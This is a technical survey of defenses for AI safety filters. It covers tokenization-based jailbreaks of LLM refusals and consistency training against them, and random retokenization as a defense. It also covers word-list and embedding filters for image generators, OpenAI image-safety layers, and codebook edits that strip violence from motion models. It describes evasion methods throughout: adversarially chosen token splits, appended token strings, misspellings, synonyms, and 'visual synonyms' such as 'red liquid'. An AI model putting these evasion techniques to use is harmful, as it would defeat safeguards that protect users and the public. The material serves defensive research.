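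Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered 94.0% of them correctly with canonical tokenization and 64.2% with random tokenization. When an attack chose the tokenization most likely to produce a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 6.1%.

Fine-tuning with StochasTok at α = 1 almost closed the gap for random tokenizations, leaving 0.3 points. It helped less against the attack than methods that draw more evenly from all possible tokenizations, one of which kept accuracy at 69.6%. A model can handle random splits well and still fail on a split chosen to mislead it. The tests used quiz questions with a right answer, so they provide little evidence about refusals.

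### Retokenizing the prompt or the answer

Wolf and colleagues prove two propositions about the smallest average loss that a perfect model could reach under such training. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct tokens. Even a perfect model has some loss if the text itself is uncertain, and the entropy H measures that remaining uncertainty.

If training retokenizes the text that the model has to predict, the minimum is

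H(X) + H(T | X)

where X is the text and T is the token sequence drawn for it. Suppose a model knows for certain that the next word is "revolution". With canonical training its loss can be zero. If the tokenizer picks one of the nine versions at random, the model can't know which one, and its loss is at least log 9, or about 2.2. The best it can do is give each version a probability of one ninth, so it will write a non-canonical version eight times out of nine.

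If training retokenizes only the prompt Z and leaves the answer canonical, the minimum is

H(X | Z)

The ideal model is the same as for canonical training, because the random split depends only on the prompt's text and so carries no further information about the answer. A question about the capital of France has the same answer however the tokenizer splits it. Retokenized prompts teach the model how to respond to tokenizations that canonical training doesn't cover, since canonical training uses only one for each prompt.

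An experiment by Wolf and colleagues shows the first result in practice. They trained OLMo-2-7B with StochasTok on both prompts and answers, and at α = 2.7, 92% of the tokens the model wrote were non-canonical, compared with less than 0.1% for models trained on retokenized prompts alone. Such output would also undermine a token ban, because a model that splits words in unusual ways can often write them without the banned token.

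The second result is about an ideal model with unlimited data, so it doesn't show that a real model will keep its abilities after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

### Consistency training

Wolf and colleagues' consistency training uses the original model's behavior as the target. It needs no labels for harmful requests and no written refusals, because the original model already refuses harmful requests in canonical form.

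1. A frozen copy of the model reads the canonical prompt and writes an answer.
2. The software draws eight other tokenizations of the prompt.
3. The model in training reads each version, followed by the frozen copy's answer.
4. Training penalizes any difference between the two models' predictions for each token of that answer.

In the main version, the penalty for one token is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

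Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v)), with the sum running over all tokens v

Here p is the frozen copy's probability and q is the trained model's. Suppose the frozen copy starts its reply with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. If the trained model starts with those words 60% and 40% of the time when given a retokenized prompt, the penalty is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The penalty is zero when the two models' probabilities match.

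The software adds up these penalties over the whole answer to get a total d for each version of the prompt. It then trains on

(d(canonical) + d(worst) + d(second worst)) / 3

The canonical term preserves the model's normal behavior. Picking the two worst of the eight versions saves computation but had no detectable effect on robustness.

Another version of the method compares the models' internal activations instead of their predictions. It pulls the trained model's activations toward those of the frozen copy in every layer, but only at the last token of the prompt. In the results below, this version is called "activation matching".

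### Results on OLMo-2-7B

The training data mixed ordinary instructions with 320 harmful requests, which made up 28% of the examples drawn during training. Retokenization made the prompts 3.62 times as long in tokens, on average. Wolf and colleagues then attacked each model with AdvTok, an automated attack that chooses a tokenization for each request, on 200 harmful requests that were not in the training data. Each model replied using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and a safety classifier judged the replies. To measure over-refusal, they used 250 safe requests that resemble harmful ones.

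| Training | Prompt length, compared with canonical | Attack success | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Model's own answers, canonical prompts | 1.00 | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| StochasTok on prompts and answers, α = 0.3 | 1.28 | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| KL consistency, ordinary instructions only | 3.62 | 31.5% | 4.5% |
| KL consistency | 3.62 | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Activation matching | 3.62 | 3.8% | 6.4% |
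| Written answers and refusals, retokenized prompts | 3.62 | 2.0% | 23.5% |

KL consistency training cut the number of successful attacks from 80 of the 200 requests to about four, with almost no change in over-refusal. The absolute figures are probably too high, since the classifier flags some harmless replies. A person checked 56 replies that the classifier had marked unsafe in earlier runs and found that 39 were harmful. A second classifier gave lower rates, but consistency training still did much better than StochasTok.

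Most of the advantage over StochasTok comes from splitting tokens more finely. When Wolf and colleagues ran KL consistency training with StochasTok's milder splits, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time. StochasTok itself, with α raised to 5.5, lowered the rate to 4.5%, but 42% of the tokens the model then wrote were non-canonical.

The training data also needs to include harmful requests. Training on ordinary instructions alone lowered attack success only to 31.5%, even though it moved the model's final-layer activations for retokenized harmful requests about three quarters of the way toward their canonical values. Training on harmful requests alone made the model refuse 46.5% of ordinary instructions. A mixture with 10% harmful requests seemed to protect about as well as one with 50%, at least for activation matching.

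Training on more tokenizations of the same requests can't replace training on different requests. On Llama-3.2-3B, with replies sampled at random instead of greedily, KL consistency training on the full set of prompts left attack success at 2.2%. With an eighth of the prompts, attack success was 6.0%, and it rose to 20.6% when the researchers drew eight times as many tokenizations of each remaining prompt to compensate. Each figure comes from one training run, but the results fit the second proposition, since splitting an old request differently adds no new content. Activation matching that also covered the answer did not depend on the number of prompts in this way.

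### Costs and other attacks

OLMo had the most favorable results of the three models tested. The next table adds the two smaller models and a different attack, BEAST, which appends a string of odd tokens to the request. The last two columns show accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school math problems, and IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions. All figures are percentages. The attack results for OLMo come from separate runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

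| Model | Training | AdvTok success | BEAST success | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 40.0 | 65.5 | 82.3 | 68.2 |
| | KL consistency | 2.8 | 81.6 | 79.0 | 63.6 |
| | Activation matching | 3.2 | 45.5 | 77.6 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 32.0 | 41.0 | 75.9 | 69.3 |
| | KL consistency | 0.5 | 22.5 | 68.4 | 47.7 |
| | Activation matching | 1.5 | 17.0 | 73.5 | 50.4 |
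| Gemma-3-4B | None | 38.5 | 46.5 | 74.5 | 73.0 |
| | KL consistency | 9.5 | 73.5 | 65.3 | 50.3 |
| | Activation matching | 4.0 | 24.5 | 20.4 | 29.0 |

Protection against retokenization carried over to all three models, but KL consistency training made OLMo and Gemma more vulnerable to BEAST. A developer who tested only the attack used to design the training would have missed this.

Activation matching reduced BEAST's success on every model, but the Gemma result is much weaker than it looks. Under that attack, 41% of the trained Gemma model's replies were broken text, such as one token repeated over and over. Wolf and colleagues reasonably did not count these as successful attacks, since broken text helps nobody do harm, but such replies don't show that the model learned to refuse. Gemma's mathematics score also fell from 74.5% to 20.4%. The trained Llama model could still do mathematics,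 but its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 57.5% to 28.2%, just above guessing.

The change in over-refusal also differed between models. After KL consistency training, Llama refused 19% of the safe requests, up from 6%, while Gemma's rate fell from 7% to 4%.

### A refusal signal that goes missing

To find out why retokenization weakens refusal, Wolf and colleagues trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on the original OLMo model's activations at the last token of the prompt. One separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other sorted harmful requests into six topics. They trained both on canonical prompts, then applied them unchanged to 63 other harmful requests in different tokenizations.

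| Tokenization | Refusal probe: labeled harmful | Topic probe: correct topic |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, same depth as the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Chosen by the attack | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time, so the model still had a good deal of information about the topics of the attacked requests. The attack damaged topic recognition no more than random splitting did. It damaged the refusal signal far more, and the probe classified two thirds of the attacked requests as harmless.

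A further experiment suggests that this signal causes the refusals. The researchers calculated the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts and added it to the model's activations while it replied to the 80 requests that had got through. The model then refused 79% of them, and unsafe replies fell to 5%. With a random vector of the same size, 92.5% of replies were still unsafe. So the model could still refuse, but the attacked prompts had not triggered a refusal. Always adding the average difference would be a poor defense, because it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts.

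The same refusal probe identified 92.1% of attacked requests as harmful after KL consistency training, 98.4% after activation matching, and 33.3% when training used only ordinary instructions. This low rate explains why training on ordinary instructions alone gave so little protection, even though it brought the activations as a whole much closer to normal. Wolf and colleagues ran the probes only on OLMo.

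### Accepting only text

A hosted service can prevent this attack much more easily by accepting only text and always encoding it canonically. AdvTok needs control over the token IDs, so this blocks it completely, with no loss of accuracy. A service that does accept token IDs could decode them to text and encode the text again, as long as it handles control tokens separately.

This doesn't help with models that people download, because they can feed the model any sequence they like. Consistency training would still apply, but fine-tuning can undo it, as it can other safety training.

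Canonical encoding also doesn't protect against changes to the text itself. Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each of the 200 harmful requests and encoded the result canonically. The untrained OLMo model's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0% to 19.5%. Misspelled words split into small pieces, much like retokenized words, and *Broken Tokens?* had already suggested that models treat unusual tokenizations as misspellings.

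Consistency training worked much better here. Unsafe replies stayed at 0% with the KL version and reached 1.0% with activation matching, although neither model had seen a misspelling in training. Training on ordinary instructions alone raised the rate to 26.5%. The KL model refused no more of the misspelled ordinary instructions than before, but it refused 6.4 points more of the misspelled safe requests that resemble harmful ones. The interface rule protects perfectly in a narrow set of cases, and consistency training extends some protection beyond them, though not to BEAST.

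### Random retokenization as a defense

Researchers tried retokenization as a defense before anyone used it to attack refusals. Early attacks added a string of apparent nonsense to a request. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) reasoned that such strings depend on exact combinations of tokens, so splitting the input at random might break the combination and leave normal text readable. They applied BPE-dropout to every prompt, skipping 40% of merges. The table shows how often three models of the time gave unsafe answers.

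| Model | With attack, normal tokens | With attack, random splits | No attack, normal tokens | No attack, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The defense cut the attack's success on Vicuna and Guanaco, but half the attacks still worked. The defense did not help Falcon. Answer quality also fell, with Vicuna's win rate against a reference model dropping from 54% to 48%. More worrying, Vicuna answered nearly twice as many harmful requests that contained no attack.

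Wolf and colleagues' later results explain that side effect. On OLMo, deep random splits of a harmful request produced unsafe replies in 22.8% of attempts, compared with none under the canonical tokenization. A developer who retokenizes every input at random disrupts the attacker's string, but also splits plain harmful requests in ways the model is least likely to refuse.

Jain and colleagues suspected this and suggested using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning. In the OLMo experiments, AdvTok still succeeded 41% of the time after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions with mildly retokenized prompts, and 33% of the time even when the fine-tuning prompts were split more deeply. The suggestion seems to work only when the fine-tuning data includes harmful requests.

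Newer evaluations of random retokenization have had mixed results. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, tested it against attacks that keep rewriting a request until the model complies. The attacks' success rates stayed high on OLMo 2 and Llama 3. The researchers could not apply retokenization to GPT-4o mini, a hosted model.

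Wang, He and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable result in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, on 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters. Retokenization lowered average attack success to about 20% for most of the 11 attacks they tried it on, making it one of the best of the four input defenses they compared. For some model families, attack success remained at 20% to 60%.

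Part of this success comes from the model misreading the request. In one case, a small model read a retokenized "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer. Legitimate questions can be misread in the same way. Stronger models generally read unusual tokenizations better, so this part of the protection should shrink as models improve, leaving only the disruption of the attacker's string.

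Wang and colleagues also tried changing the weights of three of the more vulnerable models by training them against one of the attacks. Average attack success fell from 58% to 10%. The attack used in training stopped working, and similar attacks nearly stopped working. Two attacks that rephrase requests in natural language still succeeded about 20% of the time, and one that leads up to the harmful request over several turns worked almost as well as before.

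A recent successor to random splitting changes the prompt's characters but not the tokenizer. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary search to find a fixed rule for inserting punctuation at certain points in every prompt. Across 33 models and 22 attacks, the most common score for compliance with a harmful request fell from 10 out of 10 to 2, while the average score for answers to harmless questions dropped only from 8.62 to 8.35. Some attacks still drew fully harmful answers. All the attacks tested were prepared without the defense in mind, and an attacker who learns the fixed rule could try to design attacks around it.

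## Word lists in front of image generators

Some image services check each prompt against a list of forbidden words before they generate anything. A user can get past such a list by choosing other words, as with a token ban. The list can also miss unwanted content because a picture can show something that no word in the prompt names. Output bans on text don't have this second weakness.

### From a prompt to a picture

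Many text-to-image systems combine a text encoder with a diffusion model. The text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector that also reflects the words around it. The diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using those vectors as a guide to what the picture should show. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open model, takes its text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

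Before the prompt reaches the encoder, the software searches it for each entry on a word list and refuses the request if it finds one. Otherwise the encoder receives the prompt unchanged. The check takes almost no compute and, unlike methods that erase a concept from a model or its codebook, does not change the image model.

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) report in *Latent Guard* that Midjourney, a commercial image service, blocks prompts that contain certain words. Their source for Midjourney's list is an outside website, and they note that companies disclose little about their safety measures.

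OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) mentions word lists in several categories, including public figures and living artists. The lists were based on experience with DALL·E 2, OpenAI's own search for risks and early users' results. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts before passing them to DALL·E 3. For example, it turned a request for "Lebron James as a jockey" into one for a professional basketball player as a jockey. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* describes the rewriting as a safety measure as much as a convenience.

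### Red liquid and blood

Testers of early versions of DALL·E 3 found that they could ask for "red liquid" instead of "blood". OpenAI calls such phrases "visual synonyms", meaning harmless words that produce a picture the company would want to block.

Readers of a written story can tell "red liquid" from "blood" because the phrase is slightly odd, but the two look the same in a picture. The diffusion model draws a red, shiny area, which viewers take for blood, paint or juice depending on the rest of the scene. Adding "red liquid" to a word list would block many innocent pictures, and users could still ask for "crimson paint".

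Image generators can produce unwanted images even when the user isn't trying to evade a filter. When asked for a famous pop star, an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a real one. A prompt about someone enjoying a leisurely picnic could produce an image of a nearly naked man.

Forbidden words can also lead to harmless pictures, as OpenAI found when it built a classifier to detect sexual images. It first labeled the training images by running their prompts through a text filter, which often marked harmless images as unsafe. When OpenAI corrected the labels with software that examined the images, the classifier's false alarm rate fell from 16.9% to 9.6% on one test. On images from the early trial, the share of sexual images it caught rose from 83.0% to 89.8%.

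The classifier checks every picture before the user receives it. At first it caught only one of 64 difficult examples, many of which were offensive only in a small area. OpenAI therefore pasted pieces of sexual images into harmless ones and trained the classifier on the results. It also pasted harmless pieces into other copies of the harmless images, so that the classifier would not just learn to spot pasted rectangles. After these and other changes, including a check of three overlapping sections of each picture, the classifier caught 50 of the 64.

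For public figures, OpenAI combined a longer word list with refusals by ChatGPT, rewritten prompts and another check on finished images. When tested on 500 artificial prompts that asked for public figures, the early version produced them in 2.5% of images and the released version in none. OpenAI then tried 500 prompts from the early trial that were likely to lead to a public figure, often without asking for one so directly. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, the image component refused 29.0%, and about 0.7% still resulted in a public figure. These results do not show how much the word list contributed.

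### A list that compares meanings

Liu and colleagues built Latent Guard, which still uses a list of forbidden concepts but looks for them in the vectors that the text encoder produces, so it does not need the exact word. They trained only a small added network, the mapping layer, which has 1.3 million parameters, and kept the text encoder's 63 million parameters fixed.

The mapping layer receives two sets of vectors from the encoder, one for a concept on the list and one for the prompt. It uses attention, the operation with which language models combine information from different words. It turns the concept's vectors into queries Q and the prompt's vectors into keys K and values V, then calculates

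h(p) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

where d is the length of each query and key. The softmax assigns a weight to each token in the prompt, and the result is a weighted sum of the prompt's values. Take the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered". If the scores before softmax are 0, 1, 0 and 4 for the four words, "murdered" receives 92% of the weight and "man" about 5%. The layer does this with 16 different sets of weights and merges the results. The prompt's final vector depends on the concept, so the same prompt has a different vector for each entry on the list. A simpler calculation gives each concept a vector of its own, h(c).

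Training pulls h(c) toward the vectors of prompts that contain the concept and pushes it away from the others. The name for this is contrastive learning. Each training example consists of a concept, an unsafe prompt that contains it and a safe version of that prompt, such as "a man gets kissed". In the standard form of the loss, with one matching prompt per concept, the penalty is

−log( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) )

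Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the concept and its unsafe prompt, each s⁻ is the concept's similarity to another prompt in the same batch, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.1, the unsafe prompt has a similarity of 0.8, and two other prompts have similarities of 0.2 and 0.1. The penalty is then 0.003. If the prompt at 0.2 is replaced by the safe version of the unsafe prompt, with a similarity of 0.7, the penalty rises to 0.31, and training pushes the safe prompt away from the concept.

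Liu and colleagues found that training without the safe versions lowered AUC on prompts with synonyms from 0.914 to 0.607. AUC is the probability that the system rates a random unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a random safe one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The safe version still mentions the man but not the murder, so the layer has to learn which part of the sentence matters.

Once trained, the system applies a threshold γ to the cosine distance D, which is one minus the similarity:

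the prompt is safe if D(h(c), h(p)) ≥ γ for every concept c on the list

The software blocks a prompt if its distance from any listed concept is below a threshold, γ. With γ at 0.5, it blocks a prompt that is 0.2 from "murder", 0.9 from "fascism" and 0.8 from "gun". The operator can add a concept, such as a new president's name, without retraining. Checking one prompt against 578 concepts takes about a millisecond, while generating an image with Stable Diffusion takes seconds.

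### CoPro

Liu and colleagues found no public dataset that paired unsafe prompts with the concepts in them, so they built CoPro, which has 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, wrote short image captions containing each concept and a harmless version of each caption. It also supplied synonyms for the concepts. For the adversarial prompts, an automated search replaced the concept with 20 tokens chosen to keep the prompt's meaning nearly the same to the text encoder. The search avoided the thousand words closest to the concept.

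The researchers trained Latent Guard on 578 of the concepts and kept 145 for testing. They compared it with a plain word list and with a 7-billion-parameter language model that judged each prompt directly. The table shows the percentage of prompts each method classified correctly. Half the prompts were safe, so guessing would score 50%.

| Concepts | Prompts | Plain word list | Latent Guard | Language model |
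|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Explicit | 80.5 | 86.8 | 74.7 |
| Known | Synonym | 54.9 | 82.8 | 76.4 |
| Known | Adversarial | 58.7 | 82.9 | 86.7 |
| Unseen | Explicit | 89.5 | 86.7 | 74.6 |
| Unseen | Synonym | 48.2 | 82.4 | 75.7 |
| Unseen | Adversarial | 49.4 | 81.9 | 86.2 |

These percentages understate the effect of paraphrase. Each group of three tests uses the same safe prompts, so any change in the score comes from the unsafe half, and a one-point loss means the method missed two more unsafe prompts in every hundred. For unseen concepts, swapping the listed word for a synonym reduced the plain list's detection rate by 83 percentage points and Latent Guard's by 9. The plain list lost less on known concepts, 51 points, because some of the synonyms were on the longer list.

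Latent Guard still made many mistakes. Its score on unseen synonyms is about what a filter would get by, for example, missing 20% of unsafe prompts and blocking 15% of safe ones. The plain word list also blocked safe prompts. If it caught every explicit prompt with an unseen concept, as a search for exact words should, it must also have blocked about 21% of the safe prompts. Liu and colleagues searched for each entry as a string of letters, so an entry like "gun" would also match "begun".

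"Unseen" concepts were absent from training but still on the operator's list during the test. When the researchers kept a tenth of the list, accuracy on unseen concepts fell from 86.7% to 62.0% for explicit prompts and from 82.4% to 61.5% for synonyms. Latent Guard therefore covers other wordings of a listed concept much better than it covers unlisted concepts.

Latent Guard resists adversarial prompts because it examines how the encoder represents the text. These prompts contain strange text that the encoder represents in almost the same way as the forbidden word. Accuracy was similar against three other attacks of this type, between 80% and 87%. However, none of them targeted Latent Guard itself, and Liu and colleagues warn that anyone who downloads its published weights could design prompts to get past it.

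Accuracy was lower on prompts that other researchers had collected. Latent Guard scored 79.4% on the Unsafe Diffusion collection and 70.1% on another, even with its threshold adjusted for each. The plain word list scored 47.2% and 48.5%.

They also generated images from the Unsafe Diffusion prompts and counted how many an automatic classifier considered inappropriate. The share was 47.1% without protection, 31.5% with the word list and 2.9% with Latent Guard. A version of Stable Diffusion whose weights other researchers had changed to remove "not safe for work" content reached 32.1%. This comparison favors the filter, because a blocked prompt counted as a blank, harmless image, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored zero. Changing the weights has the advantage that users can still generate a harmless picture from a risky prompt.

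CoPro does not test visual synonyms like "red liquid". The researchers told the language model to choose synonyms as harmful as the original word, typically ones like "brutalization" for "physical abuse". Software can detect the harmful meaning of such a word from the text alone, but "red liquid" becomes harmful only in a particular scene. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a word list, which takes little compute, then using Latent Guard, then a diffusion method that steers away from inappropriate content, and finally a filter on the finished image.

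### Checks on prompts and pictures since 2025

OpenAI's newer image services rely on models that check the whole request and then the finished picture. The company does not include a word list among the main safety layers of GPT-4o image generation, ChatGPT Images 2.0 or ChatGPT Images 2.5, though it may still use one.

In March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o using an autoregressive model, which builds its output piece by piece like a language model, instead of a diffusion model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three main layers of safety checks. First, the chat model can refuse to start generating an image. If it goes ahead, classifiers check the text and any uploaded images. After generation, a model trained to reason about OpenAI's rules checks the picture, as do classifiers that detect images of child sexual abuse.

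The first of these layers, the chat model's refusals, is weight-level alignment because it comes from safety training. OpenAI measured what the refusals added to the other two layers, using thousands of conversations in which testers tried to get past the safeguards. Without chat refusals, the system produced forbidden output in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. With them, forbidden output fell to 2.9%, but wrong refusals rose to 14.4%. The result might have been quite different if the refusals had been the only safeguard, because the filters had already stopped most of the forbidden images.

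OpenAI also stopped trying to block every picture of a public figure. It allowed pictures of adults who had not opted out, subject to rules against violent, hateful or erotic images, among others. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behavior, describes the wider change as a move from blanket refusals toward preventing real-world harm. A list of names cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because the same name appears in prompts for satire and for a humiliating fake.

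OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives the most informative figures on the separate layers. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce forbidden images and let the model generate pictures from them. An automatic grader decided which pictures broke the rules, and OpenAI then checked which of those each layer would have caught. In thinking mode, where the model reasons about the request and can use tools before it draws, so few pictures broke the rules that OpenAI ran the prompts more than once.

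| Measure | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Pictures that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |

In instant mode, the prompt check missed 156 forbidden pictures, and the image check caught 129 of them. The image check has the advantage of inspecting the picture itself, whatever wording produced it. The prompt check, in turn, caught 60 pictures that the image check missed.

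Before any filter acted, the share of forbidden pictures was more than two thirds lower in thinking mode than in instant mode. OpenAI attributes this to training the model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. But the share of all pictures that were forbidden and got past both checks was nearly the same, at 0.9% in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. The training probably removed mostly obvious cases that the filters would have caught anyway.

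For Images 2.5, released later in 2026, OpenAI uses language models to check requests before generation. A safety model that reasons about the rules then checks all text and images going into the generator, and the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 1.09% of a new set of difficult prompts led to a forbidden picture that would have reached the user, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The difference was not statistically significant.

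How much each layer contributes depends on the subject. For sexual content, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the requests, and 10.4% ended in a safe picture. For political content, the safeguards blocked 9.2%, and 90.4% ended in a safe picture. The highest failure rate, 2.86%, was for pictures related to crime and other wrongdoing.

These rates come from prompts designed to cause trouble, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary use. But when OpenAI released the next version in November, its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported a total of 4 billion images a week. At that volume, one failure in a million would mean 4,000 forbidden pictures every week.

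## Removing or replacing codebook entries in motion, image and language models

A codebook edit acts on a model's output, while a word list in front of an image generator checks only the prompt. Whatever words the user chose, the model builds every movement or picture from codebook entries, or codes. If a few codes encoded all the violent movements and nothing else, a developer could overwrite them, and rewording the prompt would not bring the violence back. The method therefore depends on how closely the codes match the content developers want to remove.

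### Replacing violent codes in a motion model

The models MoMask and BAMM turn a sentence such as "a man throws a punch" into the movements of an animated figure. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, predicts tokens, and a decoder turns the corresponding codes into movement.

De Matteis and colleagues tried to remove violence from both models. They used two collections of recorded movements with written descriptions, HumanML3D (about 14,600 motions) and the larger Motion-X. They listed words for violent actions and put every motion whose description contained one of them into a "forget set". This set made up 7.7% of HumanML3D and 14.9% of Motion-X. Kicks were the most common violent action in HumanML3D. All other motions formed the "retain set", which the models should still handle well.

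Their method, Latent Code Replacement (LCR), has four steps.

1. The model's encoder converts every motion into tokens, and the software records which codes appear in it.
2. For each code k, the software counts the violent motions and the safe motions that contain it at least once. It divides the first count by the second to get a score:

s(k) = N(k, violent) / N(k, safe)

3. It selects the r codes with the highest scores.
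4. It overwrites each of these with the vector of a randomly chosen safe code, plus a little random noise so that no two entries become identical.

This invented example has 100 violent motions, 1,000 safe ones and five codes. The code descriptions are only for the reader, since real codes have no labels.

| Code | Movement | Violent motions with it | Safe motions with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
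| 1 | High kick | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | Fighting stance | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | Arm drawn back | 45 | 300 | 0.15 |
| 4 | Arm swung forward | 50 | 400 | 0.125 |
| 5 | Step forward | 60 | 800 | 0.075 |

With r = 2, the software replaces codes 1 and 2. Suppose it draws code 5, with the vector (0.6, −0.2), as the safe code. Code 1 might then become (0.61, −0.20) and code 2 (0.59, −0.21). When a user asks for a high kick, the transformer still outputs token 1, because it hasn't changed. But the decoder now receives a vector almost the same as the one for a step forward, so the figure steps instead of kicking.

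The paper's text describes randomly drawing a separate safe code for each replacement, but its pseudocode draws one safe code and uses it for all of them. Either way, the edit takes about 15 seconds, whereas fine-tuning MoMask on the safe motions took about ten minutes and retraining it from scratch took about a day.

### Results on MoMask and BAMM

De Matteis and colleagues compared LCR with a model they trained from scratch on only the safe motions. They treat this retrained model as the best achievable result, so an edited model should behave as much like it as possible.

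They also adapted two methods from image generation, UCE and RECE, which edit the matrix that passes the text to the motion model. UCE calculates a new matrix that gives violent phrases the same effect as an empty prompt and changes the effect of other phrases as little as possible. RECE then looks for nearby phrases that still produce the unwanted motion and repeats the edit for those.

Three measures matter most for the results. FID is the statistical distance between generated and real motions. Lower is better on the retain set. The real motions in the forget set are violent, so a low FID there means the model still produces violence, and the target is the retrained model's FID. MM-Notox is the distance between a generated motion and its description with the violent words removed, and lower is better. Retrieval accuracy is how often software picks the right description for a motion from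 among several.

These are the results for MoMask on HumanML3D:

| Version | Forget set: FID | Forget set: MM-Notox | Forget set: retrieval | Retain set: FID | Retain set: retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.956 | 5.047 | 15.9% | 0.064 | 29.0% |
| Retrained without violence | 13.644 | 4.392 | 12.9% | 0.093 | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuned on safe motions | 1.589 | 4.912 | 14.8% | 0.088 | 28.0% |
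| UCE | 25.039 | 5.106 | 10.5% | 0.395 | 25.7% |
| RECE | 58.487 | 8.183 | 6.9% | 12.557 | 12.1% |
| LCR | 12.434 | 4.723 | 13.3% | 0.077 | 28.7% |

LCR came close to the retrained model on FID and retrieval, and closed about half the gap on MM-Notox. It hardly affected safe motions. UCE and RECE moved even further from the violent motions, but a model can also do that by producing broken movements. RECE's poor scores on the retain set suggest this is largely what happened. Both methods were designed for image models that process text differently, so adapting them may have put them at a disadvantage.

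Fine-tuning had surprisingly little effect, probably because it lasted only five passes through the data. However, the paper's supplement gives different figures for the same fine-tuned model, with a forget-set FID of 6.367 and an MM-Notox of 4.723, which is exactly LCR's MM-Notox score. If the supplement is right, LCR only matched fine-tuning on MM-Notox, although it was still much better on FID.

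The results for BAMM were similar:

| Version | Forget set: FID | Forget set: MM-Notox | Retain set: FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.353 | 4.911 | 0.135 |
| Retrained without violence | 15.604 | 4.552 | 0.566 |
| Fine-tuned on safe motions | 1.443 | 4.914 | 0.163 |
| UCE | 57.953 | 7.809 | 4.296 |
| RECE | 34.367 | 6.796 | 13.310 |
| LCR | 9.712 | 4.597 | 0.140 |

On MM-Notox, LCR nearly matched the retrained BAMM, but that model is a weaker standard than the retrained MoMask because retraining also made BAMM noticeably worse at generating safe motions.

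Replacing a few codes produced most of the effect. When the researchers replaced 4 codes in MoMask, the forget-set FID rose to 3.567. It reached 10.946 with 8 codes, 12.863 with 16 and 15.304 with 32, which is higher than the retrained model's value. The retain-set FID increased only from 0.066 to 0.081 over the same range.

On Motion-X, LCR largely failed. MoMask's FID on the forget set rose from 2.028 to 2.218, while the retrained model's was 8.435. Retrieval accuracy for violent descriptions fell from 28.9% to 28.3%, compared with 11.9% after retraining. The edited model could evidently still produce most of the violence. De Matteis and colleagues emphasize that LCR beat UCE and RECE on this dataset. It did on most measures, but those two methods also badly damaged the model's safe motions.

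They also tried to remove single actions. On Motion-X, the FID was 13.163 after they removed kicks and 1.103 after they removed stabbing, so they conclude that stabbing is harder to remove. They may be right, but the two scores use different sets of test motions, and they give no score for the unedited model on either set.

### Does one code carry one action?

LCR assumes that each code stands for a separate action. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which De Matteis and colleagues gave the model harmless prompts and inserted code 140 or code 344 into the token sequence. Code 140 made the figure kick high with its left leg, and code 344 produced a lower kick with the right leg. The small loss of quality on safe motions also suggests that safe motions rarely need the replaced codes.

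The experiment shows that one code can be enough to produce a kick, but a safety edit works only if every kick needs one of these codes, and the experiment doesn't show that.

The researchers' example of a punch made of two harmless arm movements is a problem for the assumption. They point out that violence in motion may build up over time without appearing in any single pose, but LCR scores each code separately and ignores the order of the codes. In the invented example above, the punch consists of codes 3 and 4. Both are somewhat more common in violent motions than in safe ones, but they score far below the kick and the fighting stance. Replacing only the two highest-scoring codes therefore leaves the punch intact. Replacing the top four would remove it, but would also change at least 400 of the 1,000 safe motions, including any in which someone throws a ball.

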